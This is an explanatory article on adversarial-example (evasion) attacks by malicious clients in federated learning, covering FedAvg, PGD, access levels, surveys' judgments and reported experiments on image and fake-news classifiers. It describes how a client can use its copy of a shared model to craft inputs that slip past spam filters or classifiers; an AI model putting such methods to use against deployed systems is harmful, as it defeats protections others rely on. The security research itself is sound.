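# Adversarial examples in federated learning: what a client that can read the shared model can and cannot achieve

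## What does a client in federated learning hold, and what is an adversarial example?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, without moving the data to one place. Each owner, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a central server, which merges the updates into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones and tablets in mind. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the early products that used federated learning, and medicine and finance among the fields where organisations had proposed using it.

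Federated learning keeps raw data private, but it gives each client a copy of the model. A malicious client can use its copy to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. These may also fool other clients' models, which are the same or similar. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) calls this an internal evasion attack, and gives the example of a client that uses its copy of a shared spam filter to write messages that get past everyone else's. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020), however, marked adversarial examples "limited practical use". Whether that label is right depends on what exactly a client holds and how much that helps an attacker.

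### One round of FedAvg

The standard training method, federated averaging (FedAvg), proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$, the server holds the model's parameters, or weights, $w_t$. One of the small image models that McMahan and colleagues tested has about 1.66 million weights. The server sends $w_t$ and a training program to each client in a randomly chosen set.

Each selected client $k$ then runs gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch $b$ of examples and computes the loss $\ell$, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. It works out how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights a short way downhill:

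$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The client goes through its whole dataset in this way, often several times, and ends with a model $w^k_{t+1}$ of its own. It returns this model to the server along with $n_k$, the number of examples it trained on. The server takes a weighted average over the set $S_t$ of clients that took part:

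$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

A client with 600 of the round's 1,000 examples therefore has a 60% weight in the new aggregate model, and the next round starts from that model. McMahan and colleagues write the sum over every client in the federation, which gives the same result only when all of them take part.

The server cannot keep the model to itself with this method, because averaging works by having every client begin the round from an identical copy, and a client that computes with a copy can ordinarily read it. McMahan and colleagues showed the importance of a shared starting point by training two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaging their weights. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights,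 it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

### Cross-device and cross-silo federations

How often a client gets a copy of the shared model depends on the kind of federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federations, whose clients are consumer devices, from cross-silo federations, whose clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks.

A cross-device federation typically has a million to ten billion devices and selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and a given phone will probably take part at most once, so a malicious phone may receive only one intermediate version of the model. A cross-silo federation has 2 to 100 members, such as hospitals. Nearly all of them are always available, and each can take part in every round, so a malicious member receives every version of the model during training.

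The number of clients matters much less for a client's ability to read the model than for its ability to influence it. If 5,000 equally weighted clients take part in a round, each supplies 0.02% of the average and has very little influence over training. Each still receives as complete a copy of the model as one of three hospitals would.

In some cross-silo federations, clients split the data by feature instead of by example. For instance, a bank and a retailer in the same city may hold different facts about the same customers. Avent and colleagues note that clients in such a scheme exchange intermediate results instead of model parameters, so a client does not automatically get a full copy of the model.

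### What a malicious client can do

Enthoven and Al-Ars assume that encryption protects all traffic between clients and server, which leaves insiders as the attackers to worry about. On their account a malicious client has four capabilities:

1. It can read the aggregate model.
2. It can choose the data on which it trains, and control the training process on its own machine.
3. It can alter the update that it sends.
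4. It can influence how much its model counts in the average, for instance by overstating $n_k$, a number it reports itself.

Evasion needs only read access. The attacker can train honestly on honest data, report the correct count, and compute adversarial examples on its own hardware afterwards. Enthoven and Al-Ars class the attack as passive, meaning that it changes no parameter of the system, and they regard passive attacks as generally impossible to detect. Kim and colleagues point out that neither the server nor other clients can notice the attack during training, because the attacker can do all the work locally once training is over. This applies only to computing the altered input, and an attacker can leave traces when delivering it to a victim.

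### The attacker's problem as a formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search for an adversarial example as a maximisation under a constraint:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The input is $x$, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $L$ is the same kind of loss that training is meant to reduce. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, within a set $S$ of permitted changes, that makes the loss as large as possible. The attack succeeds if the loss rises enough to change the predicted class. Even the largest loss that a permitted change can produce may not be enough.

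The set $S$ is the perturbation budget. Without one the problem would be trivial, since anybody can make a classifier stop answering "cat" by replacing the picture of the cat. Researchers usually state the budget as a limit $\varepsilon$ on a norm, which is a measure of the size of the whole change:

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of an image by up to 8 of the 255 steps on an ordinary 8-bit scale.
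- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The attacker may alter a few values a lot or many values a little.
- The $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values the attacker alters, by whatever amount.

Budgets under different norms are not directly comparable. On a 32-by-32 colour image (3,072 numbers), an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 limits a perturbation to an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. Kim and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5, which is much looser if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

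A norm also only approximates what a human observer would notice, and the sensible limit depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image network's classification of a photograph by shifting each value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding. They allowed 0.25 for handwritten digits, because those images are almost pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change. An $\ell_\infty$ limit makes little sense for text, where the attacker swaps words or characters.

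An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired label into the loss and minimises it. With only two classes, as in a spam filter, the distinction disappears. In the federated-learning literature, Avent and colleagues use "targeted" differently, to mean an attack on training that changes the model's behaviour on a small share of inputs and leaves its overall accuracy intact.

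### Why knowing the weights matters

A linear classifier illustrates the mechanism. It computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ by multiplying each input value by a weight, summing the results and adding $b$. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose the input is the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input value by 8/255, or about 0.031.

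An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score down, by 0.031 × 0.01, which is about 0.0003. On its own this is nothing. Over 3,072 inputs it comes to

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

An image that the classifier had placed safely on the positive side, with a score of 0.5, now scores −0.46.

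Now let the attacker choose up or down for each input by tossing a coin. The changes are exactly as large as before, and to the eye the image looks about as noisy. But about half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. What remains is typically of the order

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.02$$

and it is as likely to help the classifier as to hurt it. Knowledge of the weights has made the same budget about 55 times as effective, and the factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The signs of the weights do all the work here. An attacker who has three in four of them right gets half the full effect, about 0.48, so partial knowledge is worth a lot too.

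Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this account of why adversarial examples exist and tested it on a linear model, a logistic-regression classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. They also found that a nonlinear network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Training such a network on images with random shifts of the same size hardly helped, because random noise almost never points in the worst direction. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits.

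### PGD

In a deep network the worst direction changes as the input moves, so the attacker has to work it out again after each small step. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

- $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps. The attacker starts from the original $x$ or from a random point within the budget.
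- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each input value it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
- $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so that each value moves up or down by the same amount.
- $\alpha$ is the step size. Kim and colleagues describe the trade-off: very small steps take long to find an effective change, and large ones can jump over it.
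- $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection. If a step leaves the budget, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget this just means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

On the linear classifier above, PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches the limit of 8/255 after four steps and stays there, because the signs of the gradient never change. A single step of 8/255 would give the same result. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes that single step, which is exact for logistic regression but only an approximation for a deep network.

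Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of ten images, five from each of two standard datasets. The runs ended in many different places, but for a given image nearly all of them reached about the same loss. The researchers conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients will do significantly better than PGD, though they concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. If they are right, a client that has the weights needs no special skill to mount a strong attack. It also already has most of the code, because training and PGD both use backpropagation. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes them to lower the loss, while PGD computes the gradient with respect to the input and changes the input to raise the loss.

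### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

PGD requires $\theta$, and attacks are usually classified by how much of it the attacker has. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model fully, and a grey-box attacker knows part of it. A black-box attacker can only observe the model's outputs or must work on a substitute model.

Definitions of a white-box attacker differ on whether it must know the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts the training data as part of full knowledge, as does *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the first decade of research on such attacks. By that definition, a FedAvg client would be a grey-box attacker, because it never receives the other clients' data. Enthoven and Al-Ars exclude private data from the definition and call the client's access white-box. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a recent survey, also requires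 only knowledge of the learning algorithm and the parameters. The narrower requirement fits the attack better, because the PGD formula contains no training data.

An attacker without the weights can either query the victim's model or train a surrogate. If the linear classifier returned its exact score, 3,073 queries would reveal every weight, with one query for the original image and one for each of the 3,072 inputs changed on its own. Practical methods need fewer queries, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need under 1,000 against an image classifier. An attacker who trains a surrogate runs PGD on it, hoping that the result also fools the victim. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) recommends training the surrogate on labels assigned by the victim's classifier, where the attacker can get them. A client with white-box access needs neither the queries nor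 a surrogate, and the fair measure of its advantage is how much more it can achieve than an outsider using these methods.

Kim and colleagues sort the cases by training method. Under FedAvg, all clients end with the same model, so a malicious client has white-box access to every other client's model. If clients train alone and share nothing, a malicious client has only black-box access to the others' models, just as an outsider would. Personalised federated learning falls between these two cases. Clients train together but end with different models, so the attacker's own model reveals part of the victim's.

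A client's copy of the model can also be out of date. Avent and colleagues stress that the models a server broadcasts during cross-device training are intermediate versions that make no live predictions for users. The finished model goes through testing and a staged release. A phone that took part in round 300 of 2,000 therefore holds an older version of the model that the attacker's victims will run. Avent and colleagues call this "stale whitebox" access. The attacker can get an up-to-date copy if the released model later arrives on the same phone in readable form.

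### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

A client can also make other people's models misbehave by interfering with training. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, notes that writers sometimes mistake evasion for data poisoning because the attacker manipulates data in both. Poisoning changes the examples a model will learn from, while evasion changes an input to a model that has finished learning. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for malicious clients, placing poisoning and backdoors at the training stage and evasion at inference, when the model makes predictions.

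| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker changes | Effect on the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | At prediction time | The input | None |
| Data poisoning | During training | The client's training data | Different weights |
| Update manipulation | During training | The update sent to the server | Different weights |
| Backdoor | During training, and usually again at prediction time | Training data or update, then the input | Different weights, with normal behaviour until the trigger appears |

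Backdoors cause most of the confusion because using one can look just like evasion, with somebody presenting an odd input and the model giving a wrong answer. In an evasion attack, the attacker finds a weakness left by honest training and has to compute a suitable change to the input for that model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker has created the weakness and can reuse a trigger chosen in advance, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Avent and colleagues also describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is an ordinary real-world feature. A model with such a backdoor might label every green car a bird without the attacker changing the input. These backdoors are an exception to NIST's description of backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control over both training and test data.

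## Why have these attacks been called of limited practical use?

The judgement comes from a single cell of a table in an April 2020 preprint by Enthoven and Al-Ars. The table lists eight attacks on federated learning and gives, for each, the attacker (server or client), whether the attack is active or passive, how much of the model the attacker must know, and what the attack achieves. A last column, headed "Restricted to", gives the conditions the attack needs. The table lists adversarial examples as a passive, white-box attack by a client that leads to misclassification, with "Limited practical use" in the last column.

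### The label and the text around it

The other entries in that column are technical conditions, which Enthoven and Al-Ars explain in the text. For instance, they describe an attack in which a client trains a generative network to imitate another client's private data. They restrict it to federations with few clients because the attacker and victim must have one class of data in common and each must also hold a class that the other lacks, which becomes unrealistic as the federation grows. The entry for adversarial examples is a judgment rather than a condition, and they give no reason for it in the text.

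Enthoven and Al-Ars's four-sentence discussion of the attack suggests that it does have practical use. They write that attackers have "virtually no restrictions" when crafting adversarial examples, because the model is deployed to them, and that the attack can be "very effective" against on-device authentication, such as face recognition. Elsewhere they call passive attacks the more dangerous kind, because such attacks leave no trace.

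The preprint hints at what "limited practical use" may have meant. Its subject is privacy, and it says that misclassification attacks generally do not violate a client's privacy directly, though an attacker may use them to get around security measures that rely on machine learning. It also says that federated learning is susceptible to these attacks in much the same way as other machine learning. Either point could lead someone to rank these attacks low in a survey of threats to federated privacy.

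A third possibility is that they thought the attack was easy to stop. In their matrix of defences, they rate two measures as reliably effective against adversarial examples: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise. But they give both measures the same rating against the generative-network attack, which they don't call impractical. Their discussion of dropout also concerns what an update reveals, not how a model handles altered inputs.

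Enthoven and Al-Ars may have called these attacks of limited practical use because few applications resemble face recognition, where fooling the model gets the attacker something valuable, though they do not say so. Lack of access to the model cannot be the reason, since they assume that FedAvg clients have a full description of it.

### What later surveys made of it

Later surveys have mostly not addressed the question. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) says that every client in a standard federation has white-box access to the aggregate model, but it gives attacks at prediction time one short paragraph and does not assess how practical they are. It includes a long taxonomy of training-time attacks, which it says are the most common in the literature because they can modify the model while it is still in training. That gives researchers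 a reason to find them interesting, but it doesn't show that an attacker would gain more from them than from attacks at prediction time.

Evasion also fits badly into the categories that these surveys use. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues divide attacks into those that aim to change the model's behaviour and those that infer private information. An evasion attack neither changes the model nor infers anything about anyone's data, but they put it in the first category. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts it in both. Its overview table lists evasion among attacks on the model's usefulness, while its text discusses evasion in the chapter on privacy. That discussion does not call the attack limited either. It places the attack after the application has gone online, when any user can submit a crafted input, so the attacker need not have been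 a client.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 200 papers. Its abstract gives three examples of the malicious behaviour that security methods must withstand, all of which interfere with training: poisoning, Byzantine attacks (clients send the server arbitrary updates) and Sybil attacks (one attacker poses as many clients).

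These surveys show no consensus that the attacks are of limited practical use, but they contain no argument against that label either. The scant attention may reflect a view that evasion is a problem for machine learning in general and that a survey of federated learning should concentrate on problems specific to federations. That is a defensible way to divide the literature, but it is not evidence that the attack does little harm.

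### Who thinks the threat is realistic?

Avent and colleagues give the clearest argument that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion. A federation's server has to broadcast the model to its clients, whereas a company that trains a model in its own data centre can keep it there.

The same paper also says that a trained model is used in largely the same way however it was trained, and that the new openings for attack arise mainly during training. These statements are compatible because, on the paper's account, the attack is old and federation increases the number of people who can mount it in its strongest form.

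Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, dispute that participants have this access to the model in practice. They agree that each participant ideally has the global model, but note that the company running the system can encrypt or encapsulate the training on a user's device. For example, people take part in training Google's Gboard keyboard by installing an app. To get the model, they would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic, which Li, Gao and Wang consider impractical. They infer this from the design of such apps rather than from trying to extract a model from one. Their argument is also much weaker for a hospital that runs the training software on its own servers.

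They still consider one form of evasion a high security risk. In the attack they propose, malicious clients behave honestly throughout training, then train a surrogate on their own data, which also helped to train the shared model. They base their judgment on experiments with image classifiers, in which a few per cent of the clients were enough for a high transfer rate.

Li, Gao and Wang's argument about access also weakens the case for the alternative attacks. An app that seals off training well enough to hide the model also makes the outgoing update hard to alter, and they themselves consider manipulating the training even less realistic than reading the model. The argument affects data poisoning less, because someone using a keyboard app can type anything without breaking into the app.

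*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* goes further and presents evasion as a more practical threat than poisoning. The paper studies FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that lets clients' models differ but penalises each for moving far from the shared one. The attacker knows only the task, its own data and its own model, and the victim's model may be different. The paper argues that one malicious client is enough in a federation of any size, even if that client has since left. The poisoning studies it criticises allow the attacker to control up to 10–25% of all clients, and 10% of a keyboard app's billion users would be 100 million people. It also cites a review by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which found that most poisoning and Byzantine attacks are less effective than claimed in large federations, even without a defence.

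This comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The percentages are what those studies permit an attacker, and some attacks may need less. Avent and colleagues cite work in which a single poisoned round may be enough to plant a backdoor. The number of clients is also only one measure of how difficult an attack is. In the scenario in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker spreads adversarial examples widely or sends them to a chosen victim, and the attack takes effect when the victim feeds them to its model. Why the victim would do that depends on the application, and in some applications getting the victim to do it is the hardest part of the attack.

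### Four things that "limited" could mean

Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. "Limited practical use" could mean at least four different claims, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to the others.

#### The examples do not fool the model

This is the easiest claim to test. A researcher gives the attacker the weights of a federated model, runs PGD within a budget that suits the data, and measures adversarial accuracy. If the model still classifies most attacked inputs correctly, the claim holds for that model and budget. Where clients end with different models, the relevant measure is the transfer rate from the attacker's model to the victim's.

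Enthoven and Al-Ars called the attack very effective in at least one use, so they can hardly have meant that it does not work. Avent and colleagues report that white-box attacks often reduce the accuracy of ordinary image classifiers to zero on standard benchmarks. They also caution that many proposed defences have proved only superficially secure, so high accuracy under attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong. Results on images also do not establish how well the attacks work on spam filters or patient records.

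#### The attacker seldom has the right model or a way to deliver the input

"Limited practical use" can mean that the attack works in the laboratory but rarely in real deployments, for either of two reasons. One is that the client may lack the access it needs. It may be unable to get readable weights out of the software, its version of the model may be old, or victims may run a different version. Only an examination of real deployments can show whether this is so. Li, Guo and colleagues consider access to a single, possibly outdated version of the model the most general case in federated learning. If they are right, much depends on how well an adversarial example computed for an old version works on a new one.

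How an attacker can get an adversarial example to a victim's model depends on the application. A spammer only has to send the altered message. An attacker who wants to unlock somebody else's phone must get hold of the phone and present an altered face to its camera. It is hard to see how an attacker could feed altered input to a predictive keyboard, since the owner does the typing.

In vertical federated learning, where clients split the data by feature, a client's normal role includes supplying part of the input, so it needs no trick to get an adversarial input accepted. Li, Guo and colleagues describe an attack using "adversarial dominating inputs", in which a client that controls only some of the features chooses values that override everyone else's contribution to a joint prediction. The attack can cause misclassification and reduce the rewards that other participants earn for contributing.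 However, the client may lack a full copy of the model.

Demonstrating a full attack on a working product, from extracting the model to fooling a victim, would be better evidence on whether these attacks are practical than any number of accuracy figures. A lack of reported incidents would be weaker evidence, because a victim who sees a misclassified message has little reason to suspect that another client used a copy of the model to craft it.

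#### Other attacks achieve more

Enthoven and Al-Ars may have had this in mind. Their table lists no restriction for manipulating updates, and they call poisoning the shared model trivial because every client can directly influence its weights.

A fair test of the claim would give each attack the same federation, number of malicious clients and goal, then compare how often each succeeds, how long its effect lasts and how likely the server is to notice. The size of the federation could reverse the result, because in a larger federation each client's update has less influence on the shared model, but the client still receives a full copy of it. The goal also matters, since an attacker needs to interfere with training to ruin the model for everybody, but may not need to do so to get a single message past a filter.

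Even if manipulating updates were clearly more powerful than evasion, that would not make evasion impractical. An attacker who expects the server to inspect updates might well prefer a weaker attack that doesn't alter them.

#### Federation adds nothing to the exposure of any model shipped to devices

This claim is about how much federated learning adds to the danger, so it can be true even if the attack is very dangerous. If a company releases its finished model to every phone in readable form, anyone with a phone can run PGD on it, whether the company trained it with federated learning or in a data centre.

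What decides the matter is a comparison between a client and an ordinary user of the same finished product. Suppose that an outsider with a surrogate fools the model 60% of the time, and a client with the weights fools it 95% of the time. If the finished model stays on a server, membership of the federation is worth 35 percentage points to the attacker. If the model ships to phones where the outsider can read it too, the outsider also reaches 95% and membership is worth nothing. (These figures are invented for the illustration.)

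A client may still have some advantages in the second case. It could have obtained the model before release, and it holds some of the training data. Li, Gao and Wang argue that the data matter because, in their tests, surrogates built from training data worked better than surrogates built from similar data not used in training. Having the training data would mainly help an attacker who cannot read the weights.

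The claim looks weakest for cross-silo federations. If several banks train a fraud detector together and each runs it on its own servers, customers see only whether a payment goes through, but a dishonest employee at one bank could have the weights of the detector that all the other banks use.

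## How often does the attack succeed when attacker and victim run the same model?

Under FedAvg every client ends with the same weights, so an altered input that fools the attacker's copy of the model also fools the victim's, provided that both clients preprocess the input in the same way. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* gives a bound that covers this case. If the attacker's model has weights $w_A$ and the victim's has weights $w_V$, then for an altered input $x'$ with correct label $y$

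$$|L(w_A, x', y) - L(w_V, x', y)| \le \iota \, \|w_A - w_V\|$$

where $\iota$ is a constant that limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. The paper uses the bound to study models that differ. When the weights are equal, the right-hand side is zero, and the loss that the attacker computes at home is exactly the loss on the victim's model. The paper also describes methods based on FedAvg as still the most widely adopted kind of federated learning, so identical models are not an unusual case.

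Because attacker and victim run the same model, the attacker can test each altered input before sending it and discard the failures, which an outsider working with a surrogate can't do reliably. The attack's success rate therefore depends only on how often PGD succeeds against a model whose weights the attacker has.

### Kim and colleagues' measurements

In *pFedDef*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2022) report what they believe are the first measurements of internal evasion attacks. The 2023 paper that characterises these attacks is a later version of the same work. In the main experiment, 40 clients train MobileNetV2, an image classifier small enough to run on phones. They train it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers divide the photographs among three underlying distributions and give each client a different mixture of the three.

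After training, one client turns malicious. It takes images from its own test data, runs ten steps of PGD on its copy of the model, and sends the results to another client. Each step moves the input values by 0.01, and the total change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 4.5. Any wrong label counts as a success. For comparison, the researchers simulated an outsider who runs the attack on a second FedAvg model, trained from a different random seed, and then tries the results on the victim's model.

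They repeated the experiment on three other datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes, CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and Fake News has news articles that the model must classify as genuine or fake. The table gives the share of inputs that the FedAvg model classified correctly.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack by a client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
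| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Fake News | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The 2022 version reports a lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.81, but the same 0.00 under attack. It also tests a model that uses film ratings from the MovieLens website to sort users into five groups, which might receive different recommendations or advertisements. The attack reduced this model's accuracy from 0.51 to 0.00. However, PGD adds small fractions to ratings, and MovieLens users rate films in half-star steps, so a real user could not enter most of the altered ratings.

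The attack also takes little compute. The attacker computes ten gradients for each altered image, and Kim and colleagues ran all their experiments, including training whole simulated federations, on a type of cloud server that anyone can rent.

On CIFAR-10, being a member of the federation gave an attacker almost no advantage. The outsider already fooled the model on about 98% of the images the model would otherwise have classified correctly, assuming the attack corrected none of its existing mistakes. The outsider's corresponding rates were about 83% on CelebA and 59% on Fake News, so access to the weights gave a client a real advantage on those two datasets.

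This outsider, however, had a second model that 40 clients had trained by the same method for the same task. An attacker outside the federation would normally have to collect its own data and guess the architecture, and its surrogate would probably be a worse match. The table therefore likely understates a member's advantage over a realistic outsider.

The CelebA result is also weaker evidence about face recognition than it may seem. Kim and colleagues combined four yes-or-no questions (whether the person is smiling, is male, wears glasses or wears a hat) into 16 classes, so an attack counts as a success even if it only makes the model wrong about the hat. An attacker who wants to unlock a phone must make the model mistake one face for a particular person's, which is a targeted attack on a different task.

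### How large were the changes?

An $\ell_2$ budget of 4.5 means little until one knows how many values the input has and on what scale. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change to each value of

$$\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.081$$

If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about 21 of the 255 steps on an 8-bit scale. Kim and colleagues' budget would then allow changes about 2.6 times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value. A change of that size might well be visible as grain in a smooth part of the picture.

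But many training programs first standardise images by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which stretches the scale. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.datasets.cifar*, part of a library for training neural networks, lists the standard deviations for CIFAR-10 as 0.247, 0.243 and 0.261. A change of 0.081 to a standardised value is therefore a change of about 0.020, or 5/255, to the original pixel value. The total $\ell_2$ length is about 1.13, roughly two-thirds of what the 8/255 limit permits.

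The documentation for the experiments' public code, *pFedDef v1* (Kim and Yang, 2022), does not make clear which scale applies. It describes the budget only as the magnitude of the projection in PGD, and it credits the code for downloading and splitting the data to FedEM, an earlier method for personalised federated learning.

The step size also limits the attack, because ten steps of 0.01 can move each value by at most 0.1 if the attack starts from the original image. A step that moves every value by 0.01 changes a CIFAR-10 image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.55, so the budget of 4.5 begins to matter only at the ninth step, and only if nearly all the values keep moving in the same direction. If the inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is 25.5/255. If they are standardised, it is between 6/255 and 7/255, so the attack would have stayed within the usual limit throughout. The score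 of 0.00 would then be a stronger result than the budget of 4.5 suggests.

The scale matters more for the comparison with the outsider. A large budget makes it harder to see how much knowing the weights helps, because even a poorly chosen change may be large enough to work. In the earlier linear classifier example, 8/255 per value was enough to overturn a score of 0.5 for an attacker who knew the sign of every weight, but not quite enough for one who had three in four signs right. With 21/255, the first attacker could lower the score by about 2.5 and the second by about 1.25, so both would succeed easily.

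So the tiny gap on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect a loose budget. The CelebA result fits this explanation. The outsider did worse there, and the same $\ell_2$ budget allows only 0.052 per value if spread evenly over the 7,500 values in a 50 by 50 pixel colour image. But the two tasks also differ in other ways, so an experiment that varied only the budget would be better evidence.

### What did the Fake News attack alter?

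Kim and colleagues passed each article through BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers called embeddings. They trained a small classifier on the embedding for a marker at the start of the text, using that embedding as a summary of the whole article. The attack altered this embedding and left the article's wording unchanged.

The embedding in BERT's base version has 768 numbers. Ten steps of 0.01 can change it by an $\ell_2$ length of at most $0.1 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 2.8$, so the budget of 4.5 would never have limited the change. For BERT's larger version, with 1,024 numbers, the maximum is 3.2.

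A real attacker has to submit an article, so it would need to find wording that still tells the false story but whose embedding lies on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. PGD can move an embedding to any nearby point, but text changes in whole words, so perhaps no readable article has the embedding PGD found. However, a real attacker is not limited to changes of 0.1 per value. Rewriting a paragraph could move the embedding much further, and a reader would have no original to compare it with.

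The 0.00 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve by rewriting articles. It shows that the classifier's boundary runs close to the embeddings of ordinary articles and that a client with the weights can find the shortest way across it. The attacker could exploit this by writing many versions of a story, running each through BERT and its copy of the classifier, and publishing one that passes. Kim and colleagues did not test such an attack.

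The model was also weak without an attack. Its accuracy was 0.61 on a choice between two labels, which is not far above guessing, and it mislabeled 39% of articles. Someone spreading false stories might get a fair number past this classifier just by publishing more of them.

### Are federated models harder to attack than centralised ones?

Li and colleagues compared white-box attacks on models from federated training with attacks on models from ordinary training on pooled data. They split CIFAR-10 randomly and equally among 100 clients and selected 10% of the clients for each round. They trained ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and the small convolutional network (CNN) that McMahan and colleagues had used. They attacked both with ten steps of PGD within the usual budget of 8/255. On ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic image dataset, they allowed 2/255.

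A model that classifies unaltered images better may also do better under attack, simply because it starts with more correct answers. Both models were therefore trained only until they reached about the same accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each model still classified correctly, with its clean accuracy in brackets.

| | Centralised, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Centralised, full training | Federated, full training |
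|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | 0.01 (90.20) | 0.05 (90.29) | 0.40 (95.24) | 0.02 (92.31) |
| CNN on CIFAR-10 | 1.24 (75.06) | 3.68 (75.09) | 0.35 (82.41) | 3.98 (76.83) |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet200 | 3.68 (55.05) | 13.42 (55.03) | 8.41 (65.79) | 15.68 (60.59) |

These results largely remove the doubt about Kim and colleagues' budget, at least for CIFAR-10. When PGD changed each value by at most 8/255, the federated ResNet50 classified only about 5 in 10,000 images correctly. The two studies use different networks and divide the data differently, but in both, an undefended federated classifier had almost no resistance to attack on this dataset.

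Li and colleagues conclude that the federated model is more robust to white-box attacks when clean accuracy is comparable. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, this conclusion rests on a difference of 4 images in 10,000. After full training the centralised model is more robust, withstanding the attack on 40 images in 10,000 compared with 2 for the federated model. Both differences are too small to matter to an attacker. Federated training has a slightly larger advantage with the CNN, at 2.4 percentage points when training stops early and 3.6 after full training.

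The ImageNet200 results support the claim best, because the difference there is large and doesn't depend on when training stopped. The federated model leads by 9.7 points at matched accuracy and by 7.3 points after full training, even though its clean accuracy is then lower.

It is less clear that federation caused it. The centralised models used momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, and a learning rate of 0.01. The federated models used no momentum and a learning rate of 0.1. These choices can affect how a network responds to small changes in its input. Early stopping also left the centralised ImageNet200 model almost 11 points short of the accuracy it could reach, compared with less than 6 points for the federated one. A fairer test would use the same optimiser for both and vary only the division of the data.

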